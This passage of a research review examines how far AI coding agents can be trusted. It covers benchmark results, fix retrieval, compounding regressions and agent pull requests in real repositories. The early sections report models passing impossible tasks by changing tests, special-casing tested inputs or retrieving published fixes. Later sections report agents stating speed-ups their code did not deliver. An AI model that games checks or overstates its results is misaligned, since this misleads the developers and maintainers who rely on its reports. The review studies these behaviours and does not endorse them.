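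In one experiment, one expected answer in each SWE-bench task was wrong, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. The shortcuts included changing the tests and writing code that handled the tested case differently from other inputs. On short programming puzzles altered in the same way, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

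Prompt wording strongly affected how often models passed puzzles whose tests contradicted each other. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt also asked the model to pass all tests, so some of those passes came from an instruction that was impossible to follow in full. The effect was much smaller in large codebases, where a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's pass rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

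Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human worked better there for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A developer who tells an agent to keep going until the tests pass removes that option.

These percentages describe what agents do when an honest pass is impossible, which is rare in ordinary work. A search that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made of its own evaluation logs in late 2025 gives a sense of the usual rate. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks by overfitting to the tests. It found no such cases for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Unsuccessful attempts, such as editing tests that the grader later restored, were more common. A language model did the first search and people confirmed the successful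 cases, so the counts may be too low. CAISI also looked only for patches that would clearly fail in real use, which excludes most of the subtle errors that stronger tests expose.

### Removing access to published fixes

Another weakness of benchmarks built from old bugs is that the human fix is usually public. An agent that copies the fix submits correct code, but its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new bug.

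CAISI found that o3 had solved two of the 498 tasks by reading a later version of the code, and that no other model had done so. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, found this far more often in newer models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that an automated auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix.

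Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a strict harness, which removes the project's history and blocks the internet except for approved package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. The drops were smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Points lost |
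|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

In the standard harness, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points. In the strict harness, that lead fell to 6 points and Composer 2.5 came last of the five models.

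A model may retrieve a fix for a task it could have solved without it. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of tasks and retrieved the fix in 63% of those solutions, or about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14.1 points when the strict harness blocked access to the fixes. If the harness affected only the tasks where the model had retrieved the fix, the model still solved about three-quarters of them unaided. Some of the drop may also come from blocking legitimate help, such as online documentation.

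Cursor has a commercial interest in this result, since Jain recommends private benchmarks and names Cursor's own. But Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more credible. The exact figures depend on the setup. Cursor used older copies of the tasks that still contained later project history, and instructions to work without stopping increased the attempts.

### Training a model towards one benchmark

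The same question arises when developers train a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) argue that such training mostly teaches the model the benchmark's own task. JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026) describes the paper as a position paper from the software company JetBrains, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML.

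They took seven public models that other groups had trained on records of agents fixing bugs, and compared each with the model it started from. They chose tasks from Django, the largest source of SWE-bench Verified tasks, to make success easy. The models wrote a missing function from its description (generation), finished a half-written one (completion) or corrected a broken one (repair). They had one attempt at each task and no agent loop. A fourth test used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. The table shows the change in percentage points after training.

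| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
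| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Results were worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench and better in 10. The researchers themselves also trained two models on one Django task at a time. Each model improved on the task it was trained on, but results were worse in 13 of the 18 comparisons on other tasks.

The large gains on SWE-bench clearly did not carry over in full, but the evidence that training did harm is weaker. About 47% of the cases that went from right to wrong on the Django tasks were formatting failures, such as an answer wrapped in markers that the grader could not read. Two models that sometimes ignored the required format, OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, account for nearly nine-tenths of the net loss on those tasks. Generation improved slightly for six of the seven models, which looks like a small transfer.

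An experiment in the paper's appendix is stronger evidence against the broad claim. The researchers put two trained models and their original versions into an agent loop and gave them ten steps to write a missing Django function. SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6% of the tasks, compared with 8.6% for its original version. The 7B model solved 24.5%, while its original version solved none. The training had therefore taught the models how to work as agents, and this skill carried over to a different task. The original 32B model solved 64.1% without the loop, so the loop itself was a handicap on these small tasks.

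Developers who use these models inside agents may care more about the appendix than the main table. The findings also concern small open models given narrow extra training, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that large general models have improved across many kinds of coding task. Their advice to test a model on several kinds of work is better supported than the suggestion that gains on SWE-bench do not carry over to other kinds of coding task.

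### Whether stronger models have smaller gaps

SpecBench found smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores in models that did better on a general-knowledge exam. AgentPressureBench, by contrast, found that models that did better on the private data exploited the public answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

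Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. The gap in SpecBench includes honest failures, which become rarer as models improve. The other two count shortcuts, and a simple calculation shows why those can rise and then fall. Let h be the share of tasks an agent cannot solve honestly, f the share of those on which it finds a shortcut, and w the share of the shortcuts it finds that it is willing to use. The share of tasks on which it cheats is then

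h × f × w

Suppose w is always 50%. A weak model with h = 80% and f = 10% cheats on 4% of tasks. A better model with h = 50% and f = 60% cheats on 15%, and a strong model with h = 10% and f = 90% cheats on 4.5%.

In ImpossibleBench, h is fixed at 100% because nobody can solve its tasks honestly. In AgentPressureBench, h is close to 100% because the user keeps asking for more until the public score is perfect. On both benchmarks, a stronger model will look worse unless it is also less willing to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) provides evidence that difficulty matters. Nearly every model in the study attempted to cheat, but attempts were rare on easy problems, and more models tended to attempt it on harder ones.

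How often a model cheats depends partly on its training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), training that rewarded small open models for their scores increased cheating in all of them, and one coding model's rate rose from 4% to 41%. Models from different developers also tend to use different shortcuts, which suggests, according to *ImpossibleBench*, that model size alone is unlikely to explain the cheating.

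Cursor's results fit the calculation less well. Opus 4.8 retrieved published fixes for many bugs that it could apparently have fixed itself, so agents sometimes take shortcuts even when they are not stuck. The GPT models in the same comparison showed no similar rise. A stronger model should therefore make fewer honest mistakes, but its strength alone does not indicate how often it will take shortcuts.

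## Experiments on repeated changes to the same codebase

In most of the experiments so far, researchers grade one piece of work and then discard it, but in a real project each change builds on the last one, including its faults. Suppose an agent tidies the leap-year function and drops the century rule. Five changes later, another agent adds a function that calls it to count the days between two dates. Ten changes after that, a user asks for a repayment schedule running past February 2100, and the dates are a day off. The latest patch looks responsible, although its own code is correct.

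SWE-bench cannot detect such a sequence, because the grading program restores human-written code before every task. Its pass-to-pass tests also cover only behaviour that people wrote, so they would not catch a change that breaks a feature the agent added earlier.

### How a small risk accumulates

If each change has a 3% chance of introducing an unnoticed regression, the chance that 20 changes introduce none is

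0.97^20 ≈ 54%

After 50 changes, the chance that none has introduced a regression is 22%. To keep that chance at 95% over 20 changes, the risk per change would have to fall to about 0.26%.

This calculation assumes that every change carries the same 3% risk, whatever came before it. Real projects differ in how risky they are to change. If half of them carried no risk per change and the other half 6%, the average would still be 3%, but about 65% of projects would get through 20 changes without a regression, because all the regressions would occur in the riskier half.

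Faults can also make later faults more likely. This adds faults to projects that already have one, but it doesn't change the 54%, which depends only on changes made while the code is still sound.

### SWE-CI: two agents and up to 20 rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) imitates continuous integration, the practice of running a project's tests after every change. Each of its 100 tasks pairs an older version of an open-source Python project with a newer one. Agents start from the older code and try to pass the newer version's tests.

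Two agents, normally running the same model, divide the work. The "architect" reads the failing tests and the code, then writes up to five requirements in plain language. The "programmer" edits the code to meet them. The benchmark runs the tests again and returns the failures to the architect, for at most 20 rounds.

Each round gets a score between −1 and 1. Suppose the old code passes 50 of the tests and the newer version passes 60. Code that passes 55 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. Code that passes only 40 has lost a fifth of what worked and scores −0.2. The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the round scores a₁ to a_N:

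EvoScore = Σ γ^i a_i / Σ γ^i

When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more. For example, an agent that scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in three rounds has the same plain average as one that scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With γ = 2, the first gets 0.37 and the second 0.63.

EvoScore can still hide regressions because it uses the total number of passing tests, so fixing ten tests and breaking five gives the same score as fixing five. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks on which a model never broke a passing test. Most of the 20 models were below 25%, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 50%. A model could avoid regressions without finishing the task, and most models finished fewer than half of the tasks. Newer models always had a higher EvoScore than older ones from the same company.

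A 25% chance of 20 clean rounds corresponds, by the formula above, to a risk of 6.7% per round, or more if the agents stopped early. But the two agents were not allowed to run any tests themselves. In ordinary use, an agent can run the test suite before submitting and would catch many of these breakages. SWE-CI therefore measures how often unchecked edits break something, and probably overstates how many regressions would remain in ordinary use.

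On average, human developers took 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) to get from the earlier version of a project to the later one. The study itself did not run that long, and the agents did not reproduce the commits one by one.

Most models broke at least one passing test on more than 75% of tasks. A task counts if one test breaks in one round, even if the agent repairs it in the next. The figure is a share of tasks, not of agents or fixes. The title of Engineer's Codex's *Most Coding Agents Break 75%+ of Their Own Fixes Over Time* wrongly presents it as a share of fixes, although the article itself describes the result correctly. The published set has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

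### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests newer models on BOBA-Bench, which contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent has the code it left behind but no memory of writing it. The agent may write and run its own tests. After every request, hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything earlier requests established, but the agent never sees the results.

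The researchers ran ten models eight times on each chain. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | All hidden tests passed at the end | No failure at any step | Broke a passing test at some step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
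| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The last column corresponds to a regression risk of about 1.3% per request for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.8% for Kimi K3, so the 3% in the example slightly overstates the risk for these models. Agents also sometimes failed to make the requested change, and Cuadron and Gupta put the rate of these failures at 3% to 6% per request. At those rates, between 29% and 54% of chains would have no such failure, close to the range in the middle column.

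The paper's abstract reports that agents complete 95% of requests given one at a time but 51% of chains. Even unrelated requests would produce a larger drop, because 20 of them with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. The measured 51% is higher partly because agents sometimes repaired a fault before the chain ended, and partly because difficulty was concentrated in certain chains. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of the chains, and no model completed another 16%. If failures were independent, each group would be expected to contain less than one chain.

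Running the same request on different code gives better evidence that faults harm later work. Requests that followed an unnoticed failure failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' code instead of the faulty code. The damage also seems to build up. GPT-6 Astra completed 93.9% of requests when no earlier request was failing and 69.1% when three or more were, though some of that gap may arise because hard chains of requests collect more failures.

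Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. In a further experiment, the researchers responded to each failed request with a single message saying that verification had failed, and allowed one attempt at repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than on sound code. But the repairs broke other things, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

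Most of these projects are small. Half the chains start with fewer than about 1,200 lines of code, so there is less existing code for a change to break than in a large system.

### Failing tests or untidy code

Correct code from an agent could still make later work harder, for instance if it is badly organised. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separate this effect from the effect of inherited faults. They took 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. They tested five agent systems, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and obtained 1,996 pairs of runs.

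Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. In one sequence, an agent's first patch split a text file into lines incorrectly. Its second patch reused that logic and failed, although the same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

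In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed an earlier test before the new task began. Not all of these failures are regressions, since in 28% of them the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. The disadvantage disappeared in the other pairs, where all the earlier tests passed. After excluding tasks that an earlier change had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Cuadron and Gupta found a similar result: when an agent's earlier work had passed the hidden tests, every model scored within 4 points of its score when starting from human code.

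Agents' code becomes less tidy as they extend it. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program from scratch and then extend it through three to eight versions of a specification. In one problem, they build a tool that searches Python files, then add support for JavaScript and C++, and later for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into every function has to rewrite much of the program. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total, and agents never see the tests.

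The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the steps, and no model completed a whole problem. When the tests carried over from earlier steps were excluded, GPT-5.5 passed at 28.1% of steps. So in about half of the steps where it passed the new tests, it failed a carried-over test, because of behaviour that was either already broken or newly broken at that step. The test suites are demanding, and GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of steps.

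Orlanski and colleagues also measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than about ten paths through them. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid untidy code cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps where every test passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Pan and colleagues found that no property they measured in working code predicted failure on the next task, but their sequences are only three tasks long, and untidy code may take longer to cause failures.

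### Larger projects and larger steps

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first called *EvoClaw*, groups related commits from seven well-known projects in five programming languages into 98 larger tasks, or milestones. The score for each milestone combines how many of the required new tests pass with how much of the change in test results is improvement rather than breakage.

Agents scored above 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6, when they built on their own work. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but they introduced regressions faster than they fixed them.

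This drop is much steeper than the one in BOBA-Bench, and the scoring probably explains part of it. An average milestone has 17 tests of new behaviour and more than 6,000 of old behaviour, so one fault in shared code can break hundreds of tests and lower the score at every later milestone. The models are also older than those in BOBA-Bench, and the projects are larger.

The tasks in *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) are larger still. An agent receives the release notes for the next version of a Python project and has to make all the changes, which affect 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of the 48 tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The abstract gives 25% as the best result, but the results table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6% with one scaffold and 4.2% with another. The low scores show that agents struggle with big changes. Each task starts from human code and receives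 one grade at the end, so the scores give little evidence about whether faults accumulate between changes, even though the benchmark often appears beside the others as a test of software evolution.

### Whether human developers would do better

None of these studies had people attempt the same tasks as the agents. The developers' own changes pass every test in BOBA-Bench and in the sequences of Pan and colleagues, but only because the researchers discarded histories in which a change failed a test. Both studies use human code as a starting point for agents, so they compare the effects of different starting code and don't test whether people or agents do the next task better.

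SlopCodeBench compares the tidiness of the agents' programs with that of 473 human-written Python projects. Structural erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the human projects, and it rose over time in 53% of the human projects. But most of the human projects had been maintained for years, while the agents wrote new programs in a few steps. The comparison also doesn't cover regressions.

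Maintainers would probably do better than these agents on their own projects because they remember why the code is as it is, while agents in three of the experiments began each request with no memory of the last. Developers new to a project might not do better than the agents. A fair comparison would give such developers the same written requests, let them run their own tests but withhold the hidden ones, and pass the code to a different person after each change.

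## Studies of agent-written code in real repositories

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and graded the results. In a real project, users choose the agent's tasks, maintainers decide whether to merge its work, and other people then run and change the code. GitHub keeps a public record of much of this, so researchers can check which changes a project accepted, which it later undid and who repaired them, and compare agents with people working on the same projects.

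### The AIDev dataset

Much of this research uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger release of 932,791 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The release also includes comments, reviews and commits for 33,596 of them, all from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. A later version has 2.7 million pull requests.

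AIDev attributes a pull request to an agent from signs such as the account that opened it, the branch name or a line naming the agent as co-author. These attributions are usually correct. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. An agent had made substantive changes to the code in 88.9% of them, and people had written the code in 6.2%. Agent-written code that AIDev misses is harder to find, because developers can submit it under their own names.

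Two other limits matter more for judging reliability. Users choose which tasks to give an agent, so a low failure rate may reflect good code or easy tasks. A project's history also contains only the faults that somebody noticed. If an agent's leap-year function is wrong for 2100 and nobody looks up that year, the history looks the same as if the function were right. Finding such faults requires running the code.

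### Selecting 1,262 performance fixes

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi and colleagues did this for patches meant to make software faster or lighter. They started from 71,677 pull requests in the latest version of AIDev, all from projects with more than 100 stars. Six agents had opened them by late October 2025, the sixth being Google's Jules. The researchers narrowed the set in three steps:

1. A text filter scored each title and description for phrases such as "takes too long" or "lazy load". It kept 7,660 pull requests.
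2. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 independently judged whether the main change removed an inefficiency from the product itself, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled their disagreements. This left 1,613.
3. Two of the researchers read each remaining pull request, and a third settled disagreements. This left 1,262 performance fixes in 582 projects.

The third step mainly removed new features and reorganisations whose descriptions mentioned performance. Checks on the discarded pull requests suggest that the text filter missed about a tenth of the real performance fixes.

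By the end of the period, projects had merged 625 of the fixes and closed 480 without merging them, while 157 were still open. They had merged 57% of the fixes that were no longer open.

### Re-running 30 merged fixes

Qi and colleagues then measured what 30 of the merged fixes did. From the 216 merged fixes that had changed at least one test file, they chose ones that a program could run repeatedly without a network, a database or a graphics processor. Eleven were in Java, seven in Python, six in TypeScript, four in Go and two in Rust.

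For each fix, they built the code from before and after the change and timed both versions on three workloads. The smallest was the size used in the pull request's test. The next was 10 to 100 times larger. The largest was the size at which the description claimed a gain or, if it gave no such size, the largest the old code could handle in a few seconds. They ran each version 12 times at each size, alternating between the two so that a temporary slowdown of the machine would affect both.

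A fix counted as successful if it cut the median running time on the largest workload by at least 5%, the difference was statistically clear, and the measurement was consistent with any specific speed-up stated in the fix's description. Of the 30 fixes, 18 met this standard and three brought a real gain that was smaller than stated. The other nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Only four of the ten fixes with a specific stated speed-up achieved it.

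The result often depended on workload size. Eight of the 30 fixes made the code slower at one of the three sizes, and five of the 18 that improved performance did so only at the larger sizes.

The tests that came with the fixes gave almost no information about speed. The old code also passed the tests in 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on it, as it normally would with tests of correctness. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that the old code failed for a performance reason.

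Even a test that measures time can be useless if its limit is too generous. In rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, Copilot added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The code took about 41 microseconds before the fix, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

To check whether the fixes had changed the programs' behaviour, the researchers generated new tests for the changed lines and ran them on the code before and after each fix. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or harmless. The other 14 fixes changed what the program did in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle.

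In numbagg, a Python library for numerical work, the fix changed how the code calculates covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The new version goes through the data only once, using a formula of this kind:

mean(x × y) − mean(x) × mean(y)

This is mathematically correct, and adding the same large constant to every value should leave the covariance unchanged. But when the values are large, the formula subtracts two huge, nearly equal numbers, and rounding errors can be as big as the difference between them. In the re-run, the error reached 13% of the correct answer. The pull request's tests did not include such large values.

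Other fixes failed only above a certain number of items. One made a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another made a data store fail when a program registered its 32nd type of component. A test with only a few clients or component types would pass in both cases.

The researchers picked a small sample by hand, so these rates do not apply to all merged fixes. Small, self-contained changes were the easiest to run, and their gains are the most likely to disappear when a compiler has already optimised the code. Qi and colleagues therefore accept that nine failures in 30 may overstate the usual rate. The agents are also more than a year old. But the faults match those in the laboratory experiments on optimisation, and here they had reached projects that people use.

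### A faster search that missed keys

One of the 30 fixes made the code faster on large inputs but slower on small ones, and it gave wrong results for some inputs. It changed how java-util, a general-purpose Java library, looks up values in a compact map, which stores each value under a key. The old code checked the keys one by one. The agent replaced this scan with a binary search, which checks the middle key, discards the half that cannot contain the target and repeats on the other half.

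The new code ran 4.8 times faster with 600 keys. At that size, a scan needs about 300 comparisons on average to find a key, while a binary search needs at most 10. The new code was 9% slower with four keys, the number in the pull request's test. With so few keys, a binary search saves very few comparisons, and each step takes more work.

A binary search also works only if the keys are in order. Suppose, for illustration, that a program inserts the keys 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the map keeps them in that sequence:

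| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

A search for 40 written for ascending order starts near the middle, at 30. Since 40 is larger, the search discards 30 and everything before it, checks 20 and then 10, and reports that 40 is not in the map. The old scan would have found 40 at the first position.

The merged code had this kind of fault and could miss a key after a program inserted keys in descending order. The pull request's tests did not cover that case, though some of them failed on the merged code with other inputs or for other reasons. Before the project fixed the search, a benchmark with 600 keys in ascending order would have shown a large speed-up and no errors.

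### What merging depended on

A merge doesn't necessarily mean that somebody checked the promised speed-up. In one typical case from cal.com, a scheduling service, Devin reported that it had cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the pull request and merged it 1.1 hours after it opened, but neither reported repeating the measurement. The added test allows two seconds, so it would catch a return to the old speed but not a 20-fold slowdown in the new code.

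The person who merged a fix was often the one who had asked for it. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests from their user's own account, and in more than 80% of the merged cases for each agent, that user also merged the fix. Of 306 such fixes, 209 were merged within an hour, nearly all without a written comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, which draws audio waveforms, merged a Codex fix after four minutes. It was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not recalculate it, but the code checks a stored value that it never sets, so it still recalculates the frequencies every time it draws from decoded audio.

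The best predictor of a merge was the project's history with agents. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, compared with 84% for projects that had merged more than 90%. The acceptance rate also rose with experience of the particular agent, from 37% in projects that had never received a pull request from it to 70% in those that had merged at least 20.

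By contrast, Qi and colleagues found no link between whether a fix changed tests and whether it was merged. Projects merged 55% of the fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that did not. They merged 51% of the fixes that included a performance test or benchmark, which were only 11% of the total. Including a measurement in the description also made no detectable difference after controlling for which agent wrote the fix. These are associations, and the study could have missed a small effect.

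Merged and rejected fixes did differ in their share of deletions, which made up 26% of the changed lines in a typical merged fix and 15% in a typical rejected one. The difference also held within projects and for each of the three main agents. The researchers also gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each pairing a merged fix with a rejected one by the same agent in the same project. Without seeing the outcomes, the model preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, mainly because it was easier to read and added less machinery. Maintainers therefore seem to favour simple patches, but a simple patch can still be slow or wrong.

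Rejection gave little more information about whether a fix worked. Nobody stated a reason in 61% of rejections, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3%. The researchers re-ran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement. They counted a claim as reproduced if the code achieved at least half the promised improvement, so a fix claimed to double the speed had to make the code at least 1.5 times as fast. Six fixes met this standard, four brought a smaller gain, and 13 brought none or made things worse.

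One of the ten fixes that brought a gain was a narrow optimisation for a program called VibeTunnel. It waits for a pause in terminal output before updating the display. On the pull request's test stream, which arrived in bursts, this cut the number of updates by 75%. On a steady stream there was no pause, so the animation froze for four seconds.

The large apparent difference between the results for merged and rejected fixes does not show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad, because the researchers selected and judged the two groups by different rules. They also tested the rejected fixes with only three runs per version, usually on a workload that an AI agent had made up for the purpose.

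### Agent and human pull requests in the same projects

Qi and colleagues also compared how agents and people fared in the five projects with the most pull requests from both. Between January and June 2025, these projects received 1,059 pull requests from agents, nearly all from Devin, and 953 from people.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 41% | 80% |
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
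| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

The overall gap in merge rates is wide, but it disappears among changes that a second person approved. Much of it comes from people merging their own work without approval, which Devin could not do. In a separate set of 358 performance fixes, projects merged 40% of those by agents and 79% of those by people, but approved fixes from the two groups were again merged equally often.

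In at least one case, a project merged a developer's change after leaving an agent's identical change unmerged. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a framework for building agents, because they duplicated text in the model's prompt. Nobody approved the pull request, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. An agent's merge rate is therefore poor evidence of whether its code works or is worse than a developer's.

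### New problems in merged bug fixes

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents wrote for 206 Python projects in AIDev. They ran SonarQube, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without executing it, on each project before and after the fix, and counted the problems the fix added.

By their figures for each agent, 190 of the fixes (16%) added at least one problem. Most of the 1,190 problems were untidy code, such as repeated text or functions that were hard to follow. SonarQube classed only 48 as bugs, but it gave 41 of these its highest severity rating. Nearly half of the 48 were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which usually stop a Python program when it reaches that line. Tests that ran those lines would have caught most of these errors, so the lines had probably never run before the merge.

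The differences between agents mean little. Claude Code accounts for 16 of the 23 wrong calls, but the sample has only 15 Claude Code fixes, and one or two bad patches could have produced all 16. Cynthia and colleagues found no significant difference between agents in the number of problems after adjusting for the size of each change. They also had no human fixes for comparison.

SonarQube's count of 48 does not measure most of the faults that stronger tests expose. For example, a leap-year function that checks only divisibility by 4 would pass such an inspection because it is tidy and runs without an error. A binary search over unsorted keys would also pass.

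### Repairs and reverts compared with human code

Several studies compare agents with people, and their results conflict. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted how often a merged pull request soon needed a repair. It looked for later fixes in the same project that were merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each fix corrected something the earlier pull request had introduced. A researcher checked a sample of the repairs the model identified and found that about 90% were real.

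Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is modest, at a little over one extra repair per 100 merged pull requests.

It may also be too large. The search covered only pull requests in AIDev, which includes only a sample of people's pull requests, so it would miss many repairs made by people. Repairs to people's code would be undercounted the most, since people made 89% of them. The missing pull requests could also explain why 70% of the repairs to agents' code appeared to come from the agent that had written it. Rahman and colleagues, who followed the code through each project's history, found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code.

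Other counts favour agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined bug fixes by people and checked who had last changed the same file. If agents and people caused bugs equally often, an agent that made 30% of a project's commits should have made about 30% of those earlier changes. Claude Code's share was a third of the expected figure, OpenHands' was 38% of it and Aider's was 56%. But this method leaves out bugs that agents fixed, and agents repair some of their own code. The same paper also found that projects reverted OpenHands' commits 34% more often than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports mostly insignificant differences in how often merged pull requests by agents and people introduced bugs.

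A revert, which undoes an earlier change, is a clearer sign of trouble than an ordinary edit. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
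| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ significantly from people's. Much of Codex's low rate may come from the choice of projects. The human pull requests come from 810 projects that also received agents' work. Agents opened only 9,750 pull requests in those projects, but their figures cover more than 23,000 merged pull requests, so most of these came from other projects. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so some of these reverts may have undone someone else's change to that file.

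### How the choice of measure changes the answer

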